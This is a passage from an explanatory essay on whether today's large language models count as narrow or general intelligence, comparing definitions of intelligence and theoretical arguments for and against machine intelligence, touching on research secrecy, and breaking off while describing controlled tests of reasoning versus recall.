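# Is Today's Machine Learning Intelligent? The Dispute over Narrow and General AI, and What It Means for Risk and Research Secrecy

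## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Researchers commonly distinguish narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, is competent only at the task or small family of tasks it was built or trained for. General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has it at about the human level. Writers disagree on how much breadth, depth and reliability "general" requires.

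The dispute is mostly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and that drive products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some researchers hold that these are statistical tools that cannot reason, think or invent. Others hold that training larger systems on more data produces general capability, or has already done so. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its model Astra. Musser replied that month in a *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that the field reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but that by others the systems still lack essential faculties. Part of the disagreement arises because people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman ability, which is different from breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first LLMs,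 on Musser's account, were general but barely articulate.

### How a current system is made

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers collect a very large body of text, cut it into short pieces (tokens) and feed it to the network one stretch at a time. For each stretch, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, to make that token more probable. After trillions of such guesses, the network has become a program that continues text.

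Predicting text well takes more than grammar. If a passage sets out a long sum and stops before the answer, the most reliable way to predict the next token is to do the sum. For this reason, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, thinks that next-word prediction, unlike other specialised tasks, requires considerable knowledge of the world. Much of the dispute is about whether training produces a procedure for doing sums or a huge stock of remembered near-matches.

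A model that has only been pretrained may well continue a question with more questions, so developers train it further on examples of useful replies and on people's judgements of which reply is better. They then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts to solve an equation or write a piece of code, writing out its intermediate steps. The program checks each result, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make steps like those in the successful attempts more likely. An LLM trained this way is called a reasoning model.

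Finally, developers wrap the model in software called a harness, which gives it tools such as web search, a place to store notes, and repeated attempts. A model that runs in a loop with such tools, taking many actions towards a goal, is called an agent. In most products the weights stay fixed throughout. The harness carries over earlier conversations by saving text and including it in the model's input again.

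People on opposite sides often have different stages of a system's development in mind. "It only predicts the next word" describes pretraining fairly well, but not an agent with a code interpreter. But when such an agent succeeds at a task, its success does not show what the model could do without the tools.

### Three definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten definitions by psychologists and others and drew out a common core: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact they picture an agent and an environment exchanging signals in turn. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a right guess earns a dollar. With fair coins the best policy is always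 to guess one. With biased coins a good learner notices and changes its guess. The score of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule that chooses the next action based on the history so far. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments have a small K. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

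Some weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can weight infinitely many environments equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because a different weighting would rank agents differently.

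On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. It gets a high reward in one environment, which carries little weight because it is fairly complex, and almost none elsewhere. A crude learner that only tabulates which actions have led to reward would score higher. But K is not computable, so nobody can calculate the exact score of any real system. Legg and Hutter offer a definition and no test, and they leave open how well a human would score.

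The AI researcher François Chollet objects to treating skill as intelligence in the first place. Developers who know a task in advance can "buy" skill at it, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data, and neither purchase shows how the system will cope with something new. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

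skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the share of the information needed for a solution that the system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the distance between the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training and the behaviour the test requires. Chollet illustrates this with two points on a line, −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on a new point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

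Suppose two learners reach the same skill, set at 1. The first began with 0.1 of the needed information, took in another 0.2, and faced a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so its fraction is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second began with 0.6, took in another 0.3, and faced a difficulty of only 0.3, because what a system already contains also makes the test less novel for it. Its fraction is 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or a third. An examiner who looked only at final skill would rate them equal. The full measure averages such fractions over many tasks, weighting each task by the value the assessor places on it.

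Chollet also rejects any single absolute scale like the one Legg and Hutter propose. He argues that human ability is broad but specialised. For example, people easily find near-shortest routes through a few points on a map, but do far worse at finding the longest. He would measure machines against the human range of tasks, and he designed the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI to do so. He does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

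Chollet locates intelligence in the process that learns and treats the finished network as its "non-intelligent output artifact". But a finished LLM can pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, so it is not obvious whether to class it as the artifact or as a process that learns.

The third definition takes people as the yardstick from the start. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They break this down with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test scores. Ten abilities carry 10 points each, and 100 points make an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

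| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models score zero for memory storage because their weights are fixed, so neither could learn something on Monday and still know it on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers compensate by giving models very long inputs, and that such workarounds can make a model's abilities seem broader than they are. They also warn against relying on the total score, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be a kind of amnesiac. They admit that weighting the components of the score equally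 is a choice. The scores are also old. On 19 August 2026, their website for the definition still listed only these two models, so the table is of little use for judging the systems of that autumn.

Another question is what level of human performance a system must match. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also proposes profiling a system on ten faculties and comparing its results with those of samples of people. A system could beat the median person on all ten and still fall far short of the 99th percentile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds another gap in definitions of this kind, which do not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it.

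Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a different sense, to mean that scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Krakauer (2026) reminds the AI field of this meaning in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and he found the same pattern when he treated models as test-takers. On five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once reasoning models appeared. The 64% figure comes from four models, and Krakauer calls his results provisional. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which by itself would make the scores move together.

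In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring how broadly and reliably a system performs as tasks get harder. This is a clearer standard, though someone still has to choose the tasks.

### One system, two verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system called Almanac. Its developers train it on nearly everything in print and on millions of problems resembling the tests psychologists give people, then add a module that stores what users tell it. Almanac is an AGI by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities in that definition, even when the questions are reworded.

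Now someone teaches Almanac a card game unlike anything in its training. It needs ten thousand rounds to master the game, while a bright child needs five, and it is just as slow to learn every other task far from its training. Almanac does poorly on Chollet's measure because its developers needed so much data to give it its skills. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for the amount of training, so Almanac would get credit for whatever reward it earned and would lose only the reward it missed while learning.

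Two people could agree on every fact about Almanac and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Some of the argument over real systems is like this, and no experiment will settle it. But whether Almanac ever learns the game, and how many rounds it needs, are questions of fact.

### Three questions and two chains of inference

Much of the writing on this subject runs three questions together:

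- What are present systems, narrow or general?
- What can the method behind them become, with more data, more computing power or further invention?
- Is either of these dangerous?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A system can be narrow today while the method that produced it improves quickly. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 about two and a half years later. A system can also be dangerous before it is general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several "strategically relevant" kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI as they define it, including one able to engineer a pandemic pathogen and another able to run a cyber campaign against a power grid.

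The questions get tangled because people want to draw a practical conclusion about secrecy from them. AI laboratories withhold ideas, methods, the weights of their models (whoever holds the weights can run the model), and sometimes the evidence behind a forecast. A sceptic may reason that present systems are narrow, so nothing dangerous is near, and secrecy therefore protects nobody. On this view, secrecy needlessly slows science and prevents outsiders from checking claims. Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay, which cast doubt on claims that AGI was near, supports an early step in this argument.

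The final step of the argument follows almost automatically, but the first two have gaps, and the first is the weakest. Going from "narrow" to "nothing dangerous is near" also assumes that the method will not soon yield something broader and that narrow systems cannot do great harm. The second step overlooks that nobody can recall a method once it is public, so withholding it now might protect people from a danger that is still decades off.

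The opposite argument starts from the claim that present systems are general, or that larger ones will be. On this view, dangerous capability is therefore near, and publishing ideas, methods or weights would bring it nearer or put it into more hands. Secrecy would then improve safety by enough to justify its drawbacks. This argument also has gaps. A general system is not necessarily a dangerous one. Secrecy helps little if rivals find the same idea within months, and it may reduce safety if it keeps outsiders from seeing evidence that a system is dangerous. Even where secrecy helps, someone has to show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

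Refuting one chain of argument does not establish the other. Someone can think every present system is narrow and still want the weights of a pathogen-design program kept secret. Others may expect AGI within a few years but want the research published so that more people can look for its faults.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

A valid theoretical argument can rule something out for every system that meets its assumptions, however large, but it cannot show that a given product meets them. An argument about pure text prediction may not apply to a model trained with reinforcement learning and given tools. Much of a 2026 exchange in *Nature* relied on conceptual arguments of this kind.

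Controlled tests come closer to real systems. By changing the wording or the numbers in a familiar problem, an experimenter can find out whether a high score reflected contamination, meaning that the training data contained the test questions or close copies. The result applies only to the models and tasks tested, and models change fast. Tests also need to be repeated because, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes, the same system can give wildly different results on the same task from one run to the next. A good score on a puzzle test also doesn't guarantee good results on other tests. Dhar and colleagues compared models on ARC-AGI and on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, and found that the better model on one was not necessarily the better on the other.

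Researchers can also trace the computation inside a model that leads to an answer. At least in the cases they trace, this is the most direct way to tell whether the model followed a procedure or matched something it remembered, but it doesn't measure how broad the model's abilities are. Unlike a test of one model, measured trends give evidence about what the method may become, but they hold only while whatever drives them continues.

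When a machine learning system produces an invention or does paid work outside the laboratory, nobody can object that the test was artificial. One real discovery refutes the claim that these systems can never discover anything, but it does not show how often they fail or how much of the work people did. Some experts have seen unpublished results, which is a reason to listen to them. Many experts also have money or reputation at stake, and two who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may just define it differently.

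## Theoretical arguments for and against machine intelligence

Theoretical arguments against machine intelligence usually start from something a language model lacks, such as contact with the world, and conclude that the model must fail at something people can do. The main argument for machine intelligence is that intelligence best explains what the models already do.

### Form without meaning

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, separate the form of language from its meaning. (NLU is natural language understanding.) Form is whatever anyone can observe of language: ink on a page, sounds, bytes. Meaning, as they define it, is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. Their argument then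 runs:

1. Meaning links linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A system that learns only by predicting text receives nothing but form.
3. Form alone carries too little information for a learner to recover the link.
4. So such a system cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He has never seen the islands and knows no English, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. He then cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. He handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about ropes and nails, and A is satisfied. Then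 a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about. When Bender and Koller gave the same plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

As a second example, suppose a model learns from all the Java code on a public website but never sees what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller admit that asking the model to run a program would be unfair, and they say the unfairness is their point, because the training data lacks what the test requires.

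The usual reply is that text depends on the world. What people write about bears reflects what bears are like, so a good enough statistician could learn a lot about bears from the writing. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* comment that started much of that year's argument, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) call language "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". The critic Salvaggio (2026) answers in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that a human reader does the decompressing.

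The octopus story treats two different abilities as one. O cannot pick out a coconut from a row of objects because that takes perception. Telling A to lash a sharp stone to a stick takes only words, since A would do the lashing. O fails at that partly because A and B never discussed bears. An octopus that had read every hunting manual ever written would be better placed to advise A, and the story cannot show how good its advice would be. Bender and Koller say that the quantity of text is irrelevant because people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding in their sense, but a child who has learned to add can answer infinitely many sums from a few rules.

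Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems that learn only by predicting strings of text. They allow that a learner might pick up some meaning from photographs paired with text, from interaction, or even from unit tests, the small programs that check whether another program gives the right output. Many current models take images as well as text, and developers train reasoning models partly by running the code they write. By Bender and Koller's own standard, models trained this way get some contact with what the code means. Most language has no equivalent of unit tests, so for most of it the question remains open. The argument therefore holds at most for a pure text predictor, and only for someone who accepts both the definition of meaning and the claim that form carries too little information.

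In 2021 Bender and three co-authors gave the position its popular name when they called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string pieces of language together by probability without reference to meaning. The phrase has since acquired a stronger sense. Johnson, in a University of California article about the *Nature* comment, describes the objection as the claim that LLMs recombine patterns without understanding and therefore must fail on truly new problems. Much of the dispute comes from treating the claim about meaning and the prediction of failure as one claim, but the second does not follow from the first. A pocket calculator has no communicative intent, yet it correctly does sums that nobody has set before. If a model solves a new problem, the prediction of failure is wrong, but the claim about meaning could still be true.

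### Causes and explanations

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, make a related objection. To act well in unfamiliar circumstances, an agent must predict the effects of its possible actions, which requires a model of how the world works, including what causes what. They argue that text prediction yields mostly correlations between words. Suppose a harbour office's logs show that the barometer fell before every storm. A learner with only these logs could use the barometer to predict storms. But it could not learn from them that forcing the needle down has no effect on the weather, because the logs would look the same if falling barometers caused storms.

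The text that models learn from is much richer than the logs. It includes physics textbooks and reports from people who tampered with their instruments. An agent can also run its own experiments, for instance by changing a line of code and seeing what breaks. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and the readers' comments below it, Chen and colleagues answer that a system has a world model as long as it can tell how things would go under other conditions. The objection can then be tested by asking the model about altered circumstances that no text describes. Anyone who thinks a world model must be a structure inside the system will want to look inside as well. Either way, the objection is not a proof, because its premise about correlations is too strong for the text that models learn from. It may still be right that these systems have poor models of the world.

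LeCun has also argued mathematically that the longer an answer is, the more likely it is to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of making the answer permanently wrong, an answer of n tokens avoids this with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that nothing later repairs a mistake. The second assumption fails when a model rereads its working and corrects an error, and only measurement can show how often models do that.

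The physicist David Deutsch argues that today's machine learning lacks the ability to create new explanations. He is sure that a computer could think, since he holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, but he doubts that current methods will achieve this. He argues that explanations do not follow from data. A table of past eclipses may let someone predict the next one without knowing that the Moon passes in front of the Sun. Somebody had to guess that explanation, and then others had to criticise it. On this view, a program that learns to reproduce existing text, or to score well by a standard its developers fixed in advance, is not making progress towards creating explanations.

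One reply is that reinforcement learning already resembles guessing and criticising, since the model makes many attempts and a checker rejects the bad ones. A defender of Deutsch can correctly point out that the checker's standard never changes, whereas scientists sometimes revise what counts as a good answer. Even if explanations do not follow from data, however, that alone does not show that a system that learned from data cannot produce one, because scientists also learn from books and teachers before they guess. Deutsch adds that nobody can write a program to create explanations because nobody yet understands how people do it. But evolution produced brains that create explanations without anyone understanding how. A good new explanation that a machine had originated would refute his view of the method, and analysis cannot rule one out beforehand.

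### Claimed proofs of impossibility

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data needed grows so fast that only trivially small cases can feasibly be solved.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She has error-free records of what people do in various situations, as many as she can use, and any machine learning method that exists or ever will. She must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, such that

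Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn at random, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. The length of the description the situations need is n, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If there are ten possible behaviours and people might show two of them, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 20.01% of the time. Her method may even fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too fast either. Van Rooij and colleagues made the requirement this weak so that a proof of failure would apply even more strongly to real engineers.

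The proof borrows a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. Which is it? It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. (This rests on the standard assumption, which nobody has proved, that a certain class of hard problems has no efficient solution.) The rest is a proof by contradiction:

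1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings, repeat the whole process many times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats a coin, the labels are predictable. If not, they almost certainly aren't.
5. The method would thus solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

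Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys", wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, answers that the same proof would rule out image classification. Replacing "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "the name of what the photograph shows" leaves the mathematics unchanged. Yet neural networks have been able to learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard research collection, since 2012. ImageNet might be a special case, but the proof would also rule out learning which pictures are brighter than a mid-grey, which is an easy task.

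The proof goes wrong when it gives the method strings from Perfect-vs-Chance. Dr. Ingenia needed a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on any data an efficient process could generate, including data from a cryptographic function designed to look random. The paper uses one letter for both kinds of data. If the method must handle all such data, the theorem is correct but shows only that some simple rules are unlearnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, and a learner can exploit its structure, such as the rules that chess moves follow. The ideal conditions made Dr. Ingenia's task easier in several ways, but the demand for generality made it harder, so the result sets no lower limit on how hard the real task is.

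One might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour could be as hard to learn as Perfect-vs-Chance, since people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easy if the data include the written steps, and that failure to learn a cipher shows nothing of interest if its key is secret and missing from the data. A successful proof would have to define "human-like" exactly and would probably also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Image classifiers succeeded because their design suited natural images, but nobody knows whether an equally suitable design exists for human behaviour.

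The proof therefore fails. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. They are also right that something can be possible in principle but hopeless in practice. But without the theorem, they have no general grounds for telling anyone who finds an AI human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough", and each case has to be judged separately. Human-likeness is also different from intelligence, since a machine could solve problems very well while behaving nothing like a person.

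Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that machine intelligence is impossible because people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour is non-ergodic. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how these averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a player who started with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,000 but will typically have about 50 cents.

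Machine learning depends on averages of this general kind. Training reduces a model's average error on a sample, and the theory guarantees similar performance later only if later cases come from the same distribution. In a non-ergodic world, the distribution changes, so past success does not guarantee future success. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible because computers can only run mathematical models, and nobody can construct an adequate model of a whole complex system.

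Landgrebe and Smith answer two objections. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. They reply, correctly, that the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, and that it assumes there is a fixed function to approximate. The second relies on Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. They accept that the mind is physical, but point out that the principle is a conjecture and that simulating a brain would require knowing the initial state of about 10^26 particles. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that AGI is feasible because brains obey physics.

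Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on a premise from their book, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. Few people building AI systems are trying to do that. The claim that nothing guarantees success when circumstances change is also much weaker than the claim that success is impossible. People, too, face a changing world with brains shaped by the past, and nothing guarantees their success either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to such a world without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with non-ergodic surroundings without first obtaining a mathematical model of them, and the two give no good reason why only brains could do so.

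### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and explain it as sufficient breadth and depth, where clear cases such as human beings fix what is sufficient. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

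1. Individual people have general intelligence, though none is perfect or competent at everything.
2. We attribute it to other people because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current LLMs meet that standard.
5. So current LLMs have general intelligence.

Johnson sorts Chen and colleagues' evidence into three tiers. The lowest is conversation. In a test that other San Diego researchers reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The middle tier is expert performance, such as a gold-medal score at an olympiad or PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which Chen and colleagues do not require because hardly any humans achieve it.

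This is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. Its strength depends on how well rival explanations account for the same evidence. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and the two terms are not always synonyms.

They reply to several objections, with mixed success. They answer the objection that LLMs have no goals of their own by arguing that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still count as intelligent. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, was unconvinced because he finds it plausible that *general* intelligence includes forming new goals in novel situations and pursuing them adaptively, a possibility the oracle example doesn't address.

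Chen and colleagues also reject the objection that machines lack bodies. They say that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They see the demand for a body as an anthropocentric bias. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that their own definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks humans can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues can exclude those tasks, but then they are choosing which human abilities count, and a critic may choose differently. Hawking is also an odd example, because he had a body all his life.

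They compare hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to assert false things fluently, to people's false memories, which people also state with confidence. This comparison shows that error does not exclude intelligence, but it doesn't address the more specific worry that a model's errors are harder to foresee than those of a philosophy professor, who can usually tell you where her knowledge is limited. Whether models can identify their likely errors is an empirical question.

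The last objection is that a child learns a concept from a few examples, while an LLM needs vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, so by his definition the faster learner may well be more intelligent. The chess comparison cannot show which definition to prefer.

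### Same output, different process

An older objection challenges the inference from behavior to intelligence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that answers by look-up table. Its makers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could pass any typed test of that length, but all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote the table. If so, producing the right output is not enough to make a machine intelligent.

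The standard reply is that a lookup table of every sensible conversation would be too large to build. Even if only two characters could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 2^300, or about 10^90, conversations of 300 characters, while the visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. An LLM with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fits in two terabytes. It therefore cannot be storing all these conversations, and when it answers a question that nobody has asked before, it must be computing the answer somehow from what it has stored.

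The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who used the table to argue against the *Nature* comment in the discussion at Daily Nous, thinks the table's size is irrelevant because it was meant to settle a conceptual question. Once we grant that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, he argues, how big it must be remains open. He says LLMs prove that it can be much smaller than the universe.

Maudlin is right about the concept, but he cannot use LLMs as examples of small unintelligent systems, because whether they are unintelligent is exactly what is in dispute. The reply from size is also stronger than he allows, since it rules out the one mechanism that everybody agrees is unintelligent. But it leaves many other mechanisms possible, including a large collection of fragments with crude rules for combining them, and a new question may be only a slight variation on an old one. Novelty therefore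 matters as evidence to the extent that the problem is really unlike what the model has seen.

His better point is that an inference to the best explanation ought to use all the available information, including how an output was produced. Someone in a grocery shop can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learns that a nearby factory makes convincing fake fruit, a glance is no longer enough, although the apple looks the same. Similarly, knowing that a human being wrote an essay without a phone to cheat with properly affects what we infer from it. This undermines the step in Chen and colleagues' argument that requires one behavioural standard for people and machines, because asking for more evidence about a machine need not be prejudice.

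Salvaggio argues that because engineers optimise language models to produce text that resembles the product of thought, judging the models by that resemblance is circular. This objection is strong against tests of conversation, but weaker against tasks where imitating success would amount to succeeding. Salvaggio more or less concedes this for programming, where code either runs or doesn't.

In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, which explains a letter he wrote to *Nature*, Vannacci likewise denies that minds and language models are directly comparable. One reason critics give is that we built the models and know how they work, whereas the mind is a natural phenomenon we are still trying to understand. But developers know only how they trained the models. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Similarly, a biologist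 may know that natural selection shaped the brain without knowing how the brain does long division.

The most direct reply to the *Nature* comment came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations. Scores on well-known tests are poor evidence of such competence, they argue, particularly when developers train models on similar questions. They add that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly.

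Their best evidence is a comparison of people and LLMs judging the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to classify the sources confidently even when the input included a warning about the uncertainty. This difference in how they judged was also a difference in behaviour, and a searching enough behavioural test detected it. The example therefore supports improving such tests more than it supports abandoning them.

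Quattrociocchi and colleagues include Legg and Hutter's definition among the original definitions of intelligence they cite. That definition counts only reward, so a big enough look-up table would score very well. Chollet's measure is better placed to exclude the table, because the table's makers built in all its skill in advance. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cannot rest their case on Legg and Hutter and also hold that process is essential to intelligence. They can say that current systems fall short in breadth and reliability, which is a claim about results.

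### What argument can settle

Argument alone can show that a general inference is invalid, sometimes with a single imaginary case. The table is such a counterexample to "it gives the right answers, so it must be intelligent". ImageNet is a counterexample to the proof about Dr. Ingenia, although it comes from experience rather than argument. Argument can also reveal a hidden choice of definition, as with the two chess masters. Ruling out general intelligence in every machine that learns from data would require an exact description of the task and a proof that no feasible method performs it, and nobody has supplied either.

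Most of the objections yield predictions, and these largely agree. Bender and Koller expect a system that learns only from text to make mistakes as new situations arise. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on tests that people continually renew and keep out of the training data. Van Rooij and colleagues expect the resemblance to human performance to break down under rigorous testing. Chen and colleagues' position implies the opposite, at least for problems that an ordinary educated person could handle. Controlled tests can help decide between these predictions.

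## Controlled tests of reasoning against recall

To tell reasoning from recall, researchers change a problem so that a remembered answer no longer helps, while keeping the reasoning it needs as close to the original as they can. They then check whether the model still scores as well.

Controlled tests of apparent reasoning are older than computers. Clever Hans, a German horse, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer or whose faces he couldn't see. Hans failed in both cases, because he had been watching faces for a sign of when to stop tapping. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her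 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS conference. She thinks AI researchers run far too few controlled tests like Pfungst's.

Memory can raise a model's score in at least two ways. The cruder is contamination, when the question was in the training data. Mitchell also warns of what Subbarao Kambhampati, another computer scientist, calls approximate retrieval: the model has never met the question, but it has met enough similar ones to interpolate an answer. New numbers defeat a memorised answer but not a memorised method, and some of the disagreement over these experiments comes down to whether applying a memorised method to new numbers is reasoning. (Schoolteachers usually give marks for it.)

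### Fresh numbers in old problems

An early and much-cited test of this kind was GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school mathematics, and turned each by hand into a template so that a program could change the names and numbers. The models of that year lost accuracy when only the numbers changed. They lost much more when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

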